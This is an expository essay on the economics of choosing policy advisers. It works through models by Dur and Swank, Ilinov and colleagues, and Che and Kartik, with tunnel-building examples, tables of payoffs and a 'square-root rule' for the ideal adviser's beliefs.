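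The politician does better with an adviser whose leaning differs slightly from hers than with a like-minded one. If the difference is a small amount *d*, the loss from his bias is proportional to *d*², as it was when the adviser already knew the facts, while his extra effort is proportional to *d*. Halving *d* halves the benefit from effort but cuts the loss from bias to a quarter, so the benefit is larger whenever *d* is small enough. The extra effort benefits her because a like-minded adviser stops when more research is no longer worth the effort to him, even though it would still be worth something to her, since she doesn't do the work.

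In Dur and Swank's model, a moderate adviser is one who is close to indifferent between the two options. Gilligan and Krehbiel had argued earlier that moderate members of congressional committees have the best incentives to become specialists, but as Dur and Swank point out, "moderate" there means close to the median member of Congress, whose approval the committee needs. If nearly everyone in Congress wants the tunnel, a legislator at the median is no more inclined to investigate it than any other supporter.

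### How much she gains

Suppose that every value of μ from −1 to 1 billion euros is equally likely, that π costs the adviser π²/4, and that the minister expects the tunnel to be worth *p* = 0.1 billion. Then *G* is (1 − *a*²/π²)/4, and the slope of the cost is π/2. The adviser's effort is the π at which these two are equal. The table compares the minister's expected payoff under each of three advisers with the 0.1 billion she could expect if she built without advice.

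| Adviser | Leaning *a* | Chance π that the finding is real | Gain from extra research | Loss from bias | Minister's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 0.1 | 0.478 | none | none | 0.1748 |
| Half as keen | 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.0040 | 0.0013 | 0.1775 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.500 | 0.0052 | 0.0050 | 0.1750 |

In this example, the best adviser leans half as far as the minister. If *k* = *a*/π, the adviser's condition becomes π = (1 − *k*²)/2, and the minister's payoff becomes *p*(1 + *k*)/2 + (1 − *k*²)²/8. The slope of this payoff in *k* is *p*/2 − *k*(1 − *k*²)/2. The last term equals *k*π, which is *a*, so the slope is *p*/2 − *a* and the payoff is highest when *a* = *p*/2.

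The minister gains little from finding the ideal adviser. Hiring the like-minded adviser instead of nobody is worth 75 million euros to her, and hiring the ideal one adds less than 3 million. A like-minded adviser who could do the same research with 3 per cent less effort would be better for her than the ideal adviser of ordinary ability. The undecided adviser was clearly worse than the like-minded one when both already knew the facts. When both have to investigate, the undecided adviser is slightly better, but the difference is so small that the choice between them hardly matters to her.

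She gains much more if her own leaning is stronger. In this example, an adviser whose leaning is above about 0.15 does no research and just says yes. If the tunnel is worth 0.2 + μ to the minister, a like-minded adviser therefore adds nothing to her expected payoff of 0.2. An adviser with a leaning of 0.1 still does his research and raises her expected payoff to 0.235, a gain of 35 million euros. (Dur and Swank's proof assumes that leanings are not strong enough to stop advisers from doing research, but the reason for preferring a less committed adviser is the same.) Once the minister's own leaning passes about 0.3, no adviser can help her, because anyone whose warnings she would heed leans too strongly towards building to do the research.

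Dur and Swank also compare the political adviser with a private consultant who cares only about money. The politician can pay the consultant based on what he recommends and, if she builds, how the project turns out. If he doesn't mind risk, the best contract makes him work exactly as hard as a like-minded adviser and recommend exactly what she would want. But she has to pay him for his effort, which in the example costs her 0.057 and leaves her with 0.118. A political adviser works without such a payment because he cares about the outcome. Even if she paid the adviser with *a* = 0.05 a salary of 0.057, he would leave her with 0.120, slightly more than the consultant would. This may help explain the Dutch appointments, although Dur and Swank add that competition between advisers can make them less willing to do the work.

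### Advisers who look for confirmation

An adviser also chooses what to investigate. One who expects the tunnel to succeed may spend his time checking that the traffic forecasts hold up and give little thought to what could go wrong with the ground. In Dur and Swank's model, he can only choose how reliable his research is overall. Ilinov and colleagues let him choose any kind of research, including research that is good at confirming one answer and poor at detecting the other.

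In the simplest version, the tunnel will either pay its way or not, and the politician and the adviser each get 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. They disagree about whether it will pay its way. The politician either leaves the decision to the adviser or follows his recommendation, which has the same result here.

The adviser's cost of research is proportional to how much he expects it to reduce his entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. A person who thinks two possibilities equally likely has an entropy of one bit, one who is 80 per cent sure has 0.72 bits, and one who is certain has none. Economists call this approach rational inattention because it assumes that people choose rationally how much attention to give.

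Suppose the adviser ends up believing with probability *y* that his recommendation is right. Raising *y* slightly adds 1 per unit to his payoff, while the extra research subtracts λ ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) per unit, where λ (lambda) is the price of information. These amounts are equal when his odds of being right are e^(1/λ), which we can call *K*. So he researches until his odds are *K* to 1, whichever way the evidence points and wherever he began, unless he started out surer than that. If *K* is 9, for example, every adviser who does any research stops when he is 90 per cent sure.

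An adviser who starts 80 per cent in favour of the tunnel needs little evidence to reach 90 per cent in favour, but much more to reach 90 per cent against. The research plan that takes the least effort therefore usually confirms his initial view and only occasionally, on strong evidence, overturns it. Ilinov and colleagues call this confirmatory learning. The adviser reads the evidence correctly and hides none of it, and his plan is the best one given his beliefs and the effort research takes.

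The minister still suffers from this. Like her adviser, she is 80 per cent sure that a given tunnel is good, so she expects one in five to be bad. He is right 90 per cent of the time overall, but he approves 44 per cent of the bad tunnels.

| Adviser's starting belief that the tunnel will pay | Right when it will pay | Right when it won't | How often he says no | Right overall, as the minister sees it |
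|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (like-minded) | 98.4% | 56.25% | 12.5% | 90% |
| 67% (best) | 95.6% | 78.75% | 19.25% | 92.25% |
| 50% (undecided) | 90% | 90% | 26% | 90% |

The adviser who starts at 67 per cent catches many more of the bad tunnels and wrongly rejects a few more of the good ones. The undecided adviser does the most research, but he gives equal attention to both kinds of mistake, while the minister thinks good tunnels are four times as common as bad ones. She therefore expects the extra good tunnels he rejects to cancel out all the benefit of his extra research.

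### The square-root rule

Ilinov and colleagues give an exact formula for the best adviser. Let *A* be the adviser's starting odds that the tunnel will pay, so that *A* is 4 for somebody who is 80 per cent sure. Since he always stops at odds of *K* to 1, Bayes' rule fixes how often he goes wrong. He rejects a good tunnel with probability

(*K*/*A* − 1)/(*K*² − 1)

and approves a bad one with probability

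(*KA* − 1)/(*K*² − 1).

A keener adviser, with a higher *A*, makes fewer mistakes of rejection and more mistakes of approval. If the politician thinks that the tunnel is good with probability *P*, she weights the first formula by *P* and the second by 1 − *P*. The adviser's starting belief affects the total only through

*P*/*A* + (1 − *P*)*A*,

which she wants to be as small as possible. It is smallest when *A*² = *P*/(1 − *P*). The right-hand side is her own odds, so the best adviser's odds are the square root of hers. A minister who thinks the odds are 4 to 1 in favour should hire somebody who thinks they are 2 to 1 in favour, which is 67 per cent.

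The same expression equals 1 both when *A* is 1, for an undecided adviser, and when *A* equals the politician's own odds, for a like-minded one. These two advisers are therefore equally good for her, as long as both do some research, and anyone whose belief lies between theirs is better than either. She can get some of the benefit without identifying the ideal adviser.

The gap between the politician and her best adviser is largest when her leaning is strong but not extreme. If she is 60 per cent sure, he should be 55 per cent sure. If she is 90 per cent sure, he should be 75 per cent sure, a gap of 15 percentage points, which is close to the maximum. *Essays in Strategic Information Provision* (Senkov, 2023), a dissertation that contains a later version of the paper, shows that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes either undecided or certain. An undecided politician already has the belief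 that makes an adviser work hardest. A politician who is certain sees no value in research, so she gains nothing from an adviser who would do it.

A like-minded adviser is again no help to a minister with strong leanings. If she is 95 per cent sure, an adviser who shares her view does no research, because he would stop researching once he was 90 per cent sure. The best adviser for her is about 81 per cent sure. He does some research, and she makes the right decision 96.3 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent. An undecided adviser would do more research but be right only 90 per cent of the time, so she would be better off ignoring him.

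If there are more than two options, the square-root rule applies to each pair of them. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 76 per cent chance that the full tunnel is best, a 19 per cent chance that the smaller version is, and a 5 per cent chance that she should reject the project. These chances are in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1, so the best adviser's are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or 57, 29 and 14 per cent. If information is as hard to get as before, a like-minded adviser never investigates rejection seriously enough to recommend it, so a minister who hires for agreement may never hear about some of her options. The best adviser recommends rejection in 41 per cent of the cases where it is right. Overall, he is right 88.6 per cent of the time, and the like-minded adviser 85.7 per cent.

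### Is confirmatory learning realistic?

The square root comes from measuring cost by entropy, and nobody should expect a real minister to calculate it. Oddly, the best adviser under this rule is the same however much research costs, which Senkov thinks is probably an artefact of the entropy formula. But the dissertation also covers other measures of the cost of flexible research, and under those the politician still wants an adviser who is less sure than she is.

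Other work supports the idea that looking for confirmation can be sensible. The essay *Is the confirmation bias really a bias* describes a result that Zhong published in 2022. In it, a person can choose any kind of information, but better evidence is harder to get and the person dislikes waiting. That person does best by looking for rare, strong evidence that would confirm what they already believe.

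The blind spot in the table depends on the adviser looking for evidence that confirms what he already believes. A like-minded adviser who tested his beliefs by trying to disprove them, as a scientist might, would not have it, though he might still stop work too early. Dur and Swank's argument does not assume confirmatory learning, only that an adviser gains less from research when he is surer of what he wants.

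### Mismatch as a substitute for pay

A politician could also use money to get her like-minded adviser to look harder at the case against the tunnel. Ilinov and colleagues find that paying him according to what he recommends cannot lead to better decisions than choosing an adviser with the right beliefs, and it costs her money.

In the example where the minister is 80 per cent sure, a bonus for every no, worth about a quarter of the value of a right decision, would make her like-minded adviser behave exactly like the best adviser. He would say no 19 per cent of the time, so the bonus would cost her about 0.048 on average if she valued money as he does. That is more than the 0.0225 by which her decisions would improve. Hiring an adviser who is 67 per cent sure would bring the same improvement without a bonus.

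The bonus need not be money. An adviser who shares her beliefs would act the same way if he preferred not to build and that preference was worth as much to him as the bonus, a quarter of the value of a right decision. In this model, then, a difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs, so nobody could tell from the adviser's recommendations alone which one he has. This equivalence depends on one option being right and all the others being equally wrong. Ilinov and colleagues give an example with more complicated payoffs in which the right preferences achieve something that no starting belief can.

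Paying an adviser for correct decisions, whichever way they go, makes him care more about being right. But a politician doesn't benefit from doing this if she already has the best adviser and values money as much as he does. The bonus is worth paying when the adviser's views are a poor match in either direction, unless he is so convinced of them that only a huge bonus would get him to investigate.

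These comparisons allow only simple payments. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2025) studies contracts for advice that the buyer cannot check. It finds that she can efficiently get the adviser to learn whatever she wants if he does not mind risk and she can penalise him as well as reward him. A politician who could write such a contract would not need an adviser with different views to get him to investigate. But few ministers can fine an official for a wrong forecast, and it may take decades to find out whether a tunnel was worth building. If she decides not to build it, she may never learn whether the advice was right. Choosing an adviser by his leanings looks most useful in these situations.

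A politician might also use both methods. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows something similar for firms that give their managers incentive pay. Such firms do best to hire managers biased towards goals that are hard to measure, which the pay tends to reward too little.

### Can the politician find such an adviser?

Both models assume that the politician knows every candidate's leaning. Dur and Swank consider this one of their more questionable assumptions, but defend it by noting that the heads of public agencies are often former politicians, whose views are on record. Ilinov and colleagues suggest that experts build a reputation for a particular stance because it helps their careers. They concede that their model leaves out the possibility that candidates present their views strategically or draw conclusions from being picked.

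The difficulty is worse for this kind of adviser than for most others, because somebody who mildly favours tunnels and isn't sure about it leaves far fewer speeches and articles than enthusiasts and opponents tend to. An enthusiast who wants the job can also easily claim to have an open mind. Senkov suggests he might not bother, because politicians and problems vary so much that experts of every leaning are in demand. This seems more plausible for a consultant with many possible clients than for an official who wants one particular post.

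Small mistakes about an adviser's leaning matter little to the minister. If she is 80 per cent sure, anyone between 50 and 80 per cent is at least as good as a like-minded adviser. Choosing someone below 50 per cent can hurt. An adviser at 40 per cent would be right 86 per cent of the time, but one at 30 per cent would be right only 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than building without advice. If she can't judge candidates well, she should probably look for somebody on her own side who has shown doubts, and avoid people who merely claim to be neutral.

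Senkov gives historical examples of what this might look like. Walter Heller chaired Lyndon Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers and helped design the War on Poverty, which Johnson supported passionately, but Heller also argued for fiscal restraint, especially later in the 1960s. This fits the model well because Heller shared Johnson's aim but was more doubtful about how far to go. Ronald Reagan's renomination of Paul Volcker as Federal Reserve chairman in 1983, despite their clashes over economic policy, fits less well because Volcker set monetary policy and his main role was not to investigate questions for Reagan. Neither example shows that the president chose someone more doubtful to get more research.

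In the models, being undecided is also different from not caring. The undecided adviser in Dur and Swank's model cares about μ as much as the enthusiast does, and he works hard because he badly wants to know which choice is right. In practice, people without strong views on tunnels may find them boring. If the adviser with a leaning of 0.05 cares 5 per cent less about μ than the like-minded adviser does, his π falls from 0.495 to 0.469, below the like-minded adviser's 0.478, and the minister's payoff falls to 0.171. A slight lack of interest therefore removes his whole advantage. The minister should want somebody who is torn over the question, and such people are harder to find than people with no opinion.

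Dur and Swank's result also requires soft information, meaning that the adviser cannot prove what he has found. If he could, they argue, the politician would want an adviser with the opposite leaning.

### Who bears the cost of research

In both models the adviser bears the whole burden of research, while the politician only benefits from it. This is reasonable if the burden is mainly his own concentration and long hours, as Ilinov and colleagues have in mind. It is less reasonable if research means hiring surveyors out of her department's budget or postponing a decision she wants to make before an election.

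If the minister bears the same research cost as the adviser, the ally principle fully holds again. A like-minded adviser then weighs the benefits of research against its costs exactly as she would, so he does the amount she wants. An undecided adviser does more, and the extra research costs her more than it is worth. In the example with *p* = 0.1, her payoff after subtracting the cost is 0.1176 with the like-minded adviser, 0.1163 with the one who is half as keen, and 0.1125 with the undecided one.

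The best leaning changes smoothly between these extremes. If each unit of the adviser's effort burdens the minister *s* times as much as it burdens him, the same calculation as before gives a best leaning of *p*/(2 − *s*). When *s* is one half, her adviser should lean two thirds as far as she does. If waiting for his report burdens her slightly more than writing it burdens him, she should hire somebody slightly keener on the tunnel than she is, because he will do less research before he makes up his mind.

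## Advisers who disagree investigate in order to persuade

An adviser who has already made up his mind may still investigate to change the minister's. If he thinks she is about to build the wrong tunnel and she won't take his word for it, he needs evidence. Che and Kartik isolate this motive. In their model, the adviser is as sure of his opinion as the politician is of hers and wants the same thing, so neither greater doubt nor different values can explain why he works harder.

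Galileo is an example. His critics argued that if the earth moved, a stone dropped from a height would land far away instead of straight below. Galileo answered with a story about an observer shut inside a smoothly sailing ship, who cannot tell whether it is moving. He needed the argument because most people disagreed with him, and it became the principle of relativity.

### Two guesses and one piece of evidence

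The minister has to choose how much to spend on the tunnel. The right amount, θ, depends on traffic that nobody has measured. Her best guess is 5 billion euros and the adviser's is 5 + μ billion, where μ now stands for the gap between their opinions. Both have bell-shaped (normal) beliefs about θ with the same variance, σ₀², and each knows the other's guess. Both lose the square of the difference between what she spends and θ.

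The adviser chooses the probability *p* that his investigation produces a finding. The effort required, *c*(*p*), rises ever more steeply with *p*, and he can never be certain of success. If he succeeds, his finding *s* equals θ plus a random error with variance σ₁². The finding is hard information, so he can hide it but not alter it. The politician sees neither his effort nor whether he succeeded, and she cannot tie his pay to results.

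By Bayes' rule, a person who sees the finding arrives at a best guess of

ρ*s* + (1 − ρ) × (own starting guess), where ρ = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ₁²).

Both people give the finding the same weight, ρ, so once they have seen it their guesses still differ by

(1 − ρ)μ.

Suppose that both variances are 1, which means each expects to be wrong by about a billion, and that the adviser's guess is 5.5 billion. Then ρ is one half, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 billion to 0.25 billion. If the study points to 3 billion, she wants to spend 4 billion and he wants to spend 4.25 billion. He will want to spend a quarter of a billion more than she does whatever the study finds, which gives him a reason to hide some findings.

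### Which findings he hides

Suppose the remaining gap is *g* and the politician spends *a* when the adviser reports nothing. If the adviser shows her a finding that leads her to spend *D*, he would have liked *D* + *g*, so he misses his target by *g*. He does better by keeping quiet if *a* is less than *g* away from *D* + *g*, that is, when *D* lies between *a* − 2*g* and *a*. Since *D* changes by ρ for every unit of *s*, he hides a single range of findings 2*g*/ρ wide.

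In the example this range is 1 billion wide, and where it lies depends on how hard the adviser works. Suppose that the effort needed to succeed with probability *p* lowers his payoff by *p*², and that the highest *p* he can reach is 0.9. He then succeeds with probability 0.366, as the calculation below shows, and hides findings between 3.93 and 4.93 billion.

He therefore hides moderately disappointing findings and shows her the very disappointing ones. If the study points to 3 billion, he now wants her to spend 4.25 billion, and she would spend almost 5 billion if he said nothing, so he shows her the study. Che and Kartik's adviser wants the right tunnel, so strong enough evidence changes his mind too. A lobbyist who wanted a big tunnel regardless of traffic would hide the study.

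### Why silence counts against him

When the adviser reports nothing, the minister has to consider that he may be hiding something. Out of 100 projects like this one, she expects him to find nothing in about 63 and to hide a finding in about 9. Her best guess should stay at 5 billion where he found nothing, but it would have averaged 4.73 billion where he hid a finding if she had seen what he saw. She cannot tell these cases apart, so she spends the weighted average, 4.965 billion.

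She has marked him down by 35 million euros for saying nothing. Che and Kartik call this a prejudicial effect, although she is inferring correctly from what she knows about him. An adviser who found nothing suffers the same markdown, because he cannot prove it. She does not mark down a like-minded adviser, since he has no reason to hide anything.

The markdown grows with the disagreement between the politician and her adviser and with how often she expects him to find something, so reporting nothing looks worse for an adviser known to be thorough. If she thought he would find something nine times out of ten, she would spend 380 million less when he reported nothing.

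With equal variances, only one combination of the politician's markdown and the adviser's hiding is an equilibrium. Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026), in *Disliking to disagree*, extend this part of the model to unequal confidence. They find that if the adviser is surer of his opinion than the politician is of hers, there can be several equilibria, so she may not know what to infer from his silence.

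### Three returns to effort

A person's expected squared loss is the variance of what he does not know plus the square of how far he expects the decision to fall, on average, from what he wants. Without a finding, the adviser's loss is σ₀² + (μ + *m*)², where *m* is the markdown, because she starts μ below his guess and then goes lower still. If he shows her a finding, his loss is σ² + *g*², where σ² is the variance that remains. By subtracting one from the other, we get his gain from having a finding to show:

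(σ₀² − σ²) + (μ² − *g*²) + (2μ*m* + *m*²).

The first bracket is the value of knowing more about the tunnel, which a like-minded adviser also gets. The second is the value of persuading the politician, because an adviser who disagrees with her expects the evidence to bring her decision closer to his own opinion. The third is the value of avoiding the markdown she applies when he stays silent.

In the example the three are worth 0.5, 0.1875 and 0.036. His freedom to hide unwelcome findings adds 0.009, which brings the total to 0.733. He works until the slope of his cost, 2*p*, equals this total, so *p* is 0.366. A like-minded adviser gains only the 0.5, so he chooses a *p* of 0.25.

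The hope of persuading the minister motivates the adviser because the two expect different results from the same study. He expects it to find 5.5 billion on average, which would raise her estimate to 5.25 billion. She expects it to find 5 billion, which would lower his estimate to 5.25 billion and leave hers unchanged. The minister therefore benefits from work the adviser does to persuade her, even though she does not expect him to succeed.

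*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves that this also holds for many beliefs that are not bell-shaped. Each person expects evidence to move the other towards his own starting belief, and better evidence to move the other further. For instance, suppose the minister is 80 per cent sure that the tunnel will pay its way and the adviser is 50 per cent sure. If a study is right 80 per cent of the time, the adviser expects it to bring the minister down to 72 per cent on average. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, he expects it to bring her down to 58 per cent. In both cases, she expects to stay at 80 per cent on average. A particular study may still push two people further apart, but neither expects that on average.

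The theorem requires that one person's beliefs lean consistently higher than the other's, and that a higher finding always point to a higher truth. These conditions always hold when the question has only two possible answers, but they can fail when it has three or more.

Che and Kartik also offer a little evidence. In what they describe as a simple regression, majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent. Judges who have to persuade a divided audience may well work harder. But hard cases could also produce both more dissent and longer opinions, and a long opinion may contain more rebuttal without more research.

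### Can two people knowingly disagree?

Many theorists find it odd that two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. If they started from the same beliefs, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence of what the other has seen. Hanson and Cowen (2007) review the literature in *Are Disagreements Honest?* and call it a robust result that honest truth-seekers who share starting beliefs should not knowingly disagree. They attribute much ordinary disagreement to people who start out convinced that they reason better than others. Because people criticise this habit in others, Hanson and Cowen doubt that typical disagreements are honest.

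Che and Kartik avoid the result by dropping its premise that people share starting beliefs. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, defend this by noting that Bayes' rule governs how people revise their beliefs but hardly restricts the beliefs they start with. When there are few experiments or historical records, as with a tunnel unlike any other, there may be nothing to bring people's beliefs closer together. *Public Disagreement* shows that when people start with different beliefs, some disagreement remains even if they can observe those beliefs and pool everything they know.

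The adviser's confidence need not be justified, but he has to keep it, and the minister has to keep hers. Suppose she thinks he may know something and moves halfway to his guess on hearing it. The gap falls from 0.5 to 0.25 billion, and since the value of persuasion grows with the square of the gap, he loses three quarters of his motive to persuade her. If she accepted his opinion entirely, he would have no more reason to work than a like-minded adviser. The persuasion motive is therefore strongest when both people are stubborn and weak when they respect each other's judgement.

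### Why some disagreement beats none

A different opinion makes the adviser work harder but also tell the politician less of what he finds. In the example, her expected loss is 1 with no adviser and 0.875 with a like-minded one. If she hired the adviser who guesses 5.5 billion and he worked no harder, so that *p* stayed at 0.25, his hiding of findings would raise her loss to 0.880, and the like-minded adviser would still be best. But he raises *p* to 0.366, which lowers her loss to 0.825, so his extra effort reduces her loss by about ten times as much as the hiding increases it.

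Che and Kartik prove that the adviser's effort always rises with the difference of opinion, μ, and that the politician is always better off with an adviser who differs from her to some degree than with one who shares her opinion. This holds even if the evidence is poor and leaves much of the disagreement unresolved. Their proof considers the case where μ is very small.

The adviser's effort is the same whether he leans up or down, so it is lowest at μ = 0, and a tiny change in his opinion there has no first-order effect on it. Such a change has no first-order effect on the politician's loss from hidden findings either. Whether disagreement helps her therefore depends on how quickly the effort and the loss grow as μ moves away from zero. The value of persuasion, and with it the extra effort, grows with μ². The range of hidden findings is proportional to μ, and her squared error within that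 range grows with μ², so her loss grows with μ³. As μ approaches zero, the harm shrinks faster than the benefit, as in Dur and Swank's model, so a small enough disagreement must help her.

The markdown for silence hardly matters in this proof, because its effect on effort also grows only with μ³. When the disagreement is small, the effect on effort comes almost entirely from the adviser's wish to persuade. When it is larger, the markdown matters more. If the politician expects an adviser to work hard, she marks down his silence more, which makes him work harder. Che and Kartik note that the same adviser may then have several possible levels of effort, depending on what she expects of him.

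In the example, the minister would do slightly worse if she could see every finding as soon as the adviser got it. He would no longer fear the markdown or be able to hide bad news, so *p* would fall to 0.344 and her loss would rise from 0.825 to 0.828. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) gives a stronger result for an adviser who shares the decision maker's starting beliefs and only wants to sway her. If he has to reveal everything, he gathers no evidence, because he expects it to leave her belief unchanged on average. When evidence is easier to hide, he gathers more, and her suspicion of silence limits how much he hides, so she can end up better informed.

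### Believing something else and wanting something else

So far the adviser wants what the politician wants. Now suppose that he would spend *b* billion more than she would even if both knew θ, and that she sees all his findings. Without a finding, he expects her decision to fall μ + *b* short of what he wants. With one, he expects it to fall (1 − ρ)μ + *b* short. His gain from a finding is then

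(σ₀² − σ²) + (2ρ − ρ²)μ² + 2ρ*b*μ.

When both variances are 1, this is 0.5 + 0.75μ² + *b*μ, and *p* is half of it. The table gives these values for five advisers. The last column gives the width of the range of findings each would hide if he could.

| Adviser | Expected distance from his wish without a finding | With a finding | Effort *p* | Politician's expected loss | Range he would hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
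| Like-minded | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.875 | none |
| Expects 0.5 more than she does | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.828 | 1 billion |
| Wants 0.5 more than she does | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 2 billion |
| Zealot: expects and wants 0.5 more | 1 | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.766 | 3 billion |
| Sceptic: wants 0.5 more, expects 0.5 less | 0 | 0.25 | 0.219 | 0.891 | 1 billion |

The adviser who differs from the politician only in what he wants works no harder than a like-minded one. He agrees with her about what the traffic count is likely to show, so he does not expect it to move her toward the tunnel he wants. He is as unhappy with her plan as the adviser who differs only in expecting more traffic, but he sees no way to change it by investigating.

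Che and Kartik call an adviser a zealot if he thinks the evidence will support what he already wants. The zealot expects the minister's decision to be a billion too low. His loss grows with the square of that gap, so narrowing it by a quarter of a billion reduces his loss more than it would for someone who started closer. His preference alone gives him no reason to investigate, but it strengthens the reason his opinion gives him.

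The sceptic in the table would like a bigger tunnel than the minister would, but he expects a proper study to support a smaller one. These two leanings cancel out, so before anyone investigates he wants to spend exactly the 5 billion she already plans to spend. He would look like an ally at a job interview, but he would put less effort into investigating than any other adviser in the table, because he expects any evidence to move her away from a plan he already likes. A minister who hires an adviser because he agrees with her plan should therefore find out why he agrees.

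If the advisers can hide their findings, an adviser who differs only in preference does work harder, to escape the markdown. In the example his *p* rises from 0.25 to about 0.325, but he hides so much that the politician's loss falls only from 0.875 to 0.873. An equal difference of opinion lowers it to 0.825. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, which assumes a different cost of effort, a small difference of preference makes her worse off. The difference starts to help her only at about 1.4, twice the standard deviation of her uncertainty about θ, and few ministers would consider an adviser that far from them.

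A small difference in beliefs therefore helps a politician, but a small difference in values alone may not. This matters for advice to hire across party lines, because a colleague from another party has a special reason to investigate traffic if they think the official forecast is wrong, but not if they just want more money for railways. The minister could ask candidates what they expect a good traffic count to show, although a candidate who knows why she is asking can give her the answer she wants.

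Che and Kartik describe a combination of opinion and preference that leaves the adviser no reason to hide findings. Suppose he guesses 6 billion but is thriftier than the minister and would spend half a billion less than she would if both knew θ. After any finding, his higher guess and his thrift cancel out exactly, so they want the same tunnel and he shows her everything. He still thinks she underestimates the traffic, so he chooses a *p* of 0.375, and her loss falls to 0.813. To pick him out, she would have to know both his opinion and his thrift precisely, so this is more a theoretical limit than a hiring rule.

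### An adviser who can choose his evidence

In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser chooses only how much effort to put into investigating. A real adviser can also choose which routes to survey and which questions to leave out, and he might use this freedom to gather evidence that is persuasive rather than informative.

Alonso and Câmara study a persuader who can design any test at no cost. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put effort into a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals his estimate of its value. The value is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician puts the probabilities at 85, 10 and 5 per cent, for an average of 1.1, and the bureaucrat puts them at 10, 40 and 50 per cent, for an average of 1.7. The politician thinks the bureaucrat is already too optimistic, so to her, a test that revealed the exact value would probably lower his estimate. Her best test shows only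 whether the value is 1.5. If it is, the bureaucrat's estimate falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his estimate rises to 1.83. The politician thinks a rise is 90 per cent likely, so she expects his estimate to average 1.8.

This test breaks one of the conditions of the theorem by Kartik and colleagues, because the result "not 1.5" points neither up nor down. The test moves the bureaucrat's belief further from the politician's, and the politician chose it for that reason. The best test for a persuader of this kind is often one that he thinks is more likely to give favourable results than his audience does. That test often leaves out some information, even when the audience is less optimistic than he is.

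Alonso and Câmara give the example of American police departments that ran trials of body-worn cameras. Critics argued that officers who watched the footage before writing their reports would adjust the reports to fit it. The trials' designers could have tested this at no extra cost by having some officers, chosen at random, write their reports first. But they wanted legislators to approve their proposed rules, and they let every officer in the trial watch the footage.

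The objection is much weaker against an adviser who differs from the politician only in opinion. He does best when she builds exactly the right tunnel, so if he could choose any test for free, he would choose one that revealed θ completely. The politician in the example, by contrast, has a different preference, because she wants more effort whatever the project is worth. An adviser with a different opinion might still slant his work when he can't get conclusive evidence, for example by studying the one road where he is sure traffic will grow. But he would prefer conclusive evidence if he could get it, while a pure persuader might still prefer slanted evidence.

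A persuader looks for different evidence when he can investigate in secret. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), a biased expert chooses in private what to learn. To adapt Escudé's example to the tunnel, suppose everyone thinks it has a 25 per cent chance of paying its way. The minister would build a small version if she thought the chance was at least 40 per cent, and the full version if she thought it was at least 80 per cent. The adviser wants her to build the tunnel whether or not it would pay its way, and the full version is worth three times as much to him as the small one. The only kind of proof he can show her establishes that the chance is at least 50 per cent.

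If she could watch him work, he would plan research that left the chance at either 0 or 80 per cent. When she can't watch, he gains by settling for weaker evidence, because he can then show her proof more often that the chance is at least 50 per cent. She knows this, so she takes the proof to mean that the chance is exactly 50 per cent and builds the small tunnel. He therefore does just enough research to reach 50 per cent. If he could also prove that the chance was at least 90 per cent, he would plan his research to reach 90 per cent instead.

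The minister can therefore influence what a biased adviser investigates by deciding what she accepts as proof. Escudé finds that the minister learns the most when she can verify only conclusive good news, because the adviser then finds out the whole truth and reports it. But research takes no effort in this model. An adviser who has to work for his evidence might give up if she demanded certainty about traffic in 2060.

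### How far apart they should be

If the politician sees all the findings, an adviser works harder the more the two of them disagree, so she should appoint the most extreme adviser available. But Che and Kartik give two reasons why she should choose someone much less extreme.

An adviser whose opinion is very different from the politician's may see less point in investigating, because he expects her to ignore many of his findings. People tend to dismiss evidence that conflicts with what they believe, and he expects his findings to conflict with her opinion. She may also be unsure how competent he is, in which case she may rationally conclude that a surprising result is a mistake. Some difference of opinion is still better than none if her bias or her doubts about him are mild. Che and Kartik infer that politicians should appoint advisers closer to their own opinions when the advisers' expertise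 is less well established.

An adviser may also dislike open disagreement. Khalmetski and colleagues consider an adviser who cares only about how much the minister thinks they disagree, and who shows her a finding only if it would make their opinions look close enough. They find that she learns more from such an adviser when his starting opinion is further from hers. An adviser without that concern discloses less when he starts further from her, as in Che and Kartik's model. A minister who wants candid reports therefore needs to know whether an adviser wants the right tunnel or wants to stay on good terms with her. Advisers of the second sort would rather work for somebody who already agrees with them, so she may have trouble recruiting one whose opinion is far from hers.

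Che and Kartik also argue that their main results hold when the adviser does other kinds of work. Suppose that effort makes his evidence more precise instead of more likely to turn up, and that the politician can see how precise it is. More precise evidence changes her mind more, so an adviser who disagrees with her still has more reason to work. Or suppose that he can doctor his findings at some cost, and that precise findings are harder to doctor. She will then discount vague reports most when the adviser's views are far from hers, and he can avoid this by making his reports precise. Che and Kartik sketch these arguments without the full proofs they give for the main model. But a similar result appears in *Culture Clash*, a theory of mergers between firms, in which shared beliefs lead to more communication and delegation but less experimentation and information collection.

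The adviser's pay matters more than these changes. An adviser who works harder may want a higher salary. If the minister has to repay him for all his effort, and values money as he does, the advantage of disagreement disappears. With public findings in the example, repaying the like-minded adviser adds 0.063 to her loss, for a total of 0.938, while repaying the adviser who guesses 5.5 billion adds 0.118, for a total of 0.946. Che and Kartik show that some disagreement is still worth having if she cares more about good decisions, relative to money, than the adviser does. It is also worth having if he expects her to hire somebody closer to her own opinion should he refuse, because he will then accept less than full repayment to keep that person out. Both conditions seem likely to hold for a minister who chooses among people with strong opinions about tunnels. She must also keep the power to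 decide, because an adviser who held it would not need to persuade anyone.

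## In which direction the adviser should differ

The two arguments for an adviser with different views seem to lead to different choices. If the adviser can only tell the politician what to do, she should hire somebody on her own side who is less sure than she is. If he can show her evidence, though, Dur and Swank expect her to choose an opponent, because an opponent would have the strongest reason to collect it.

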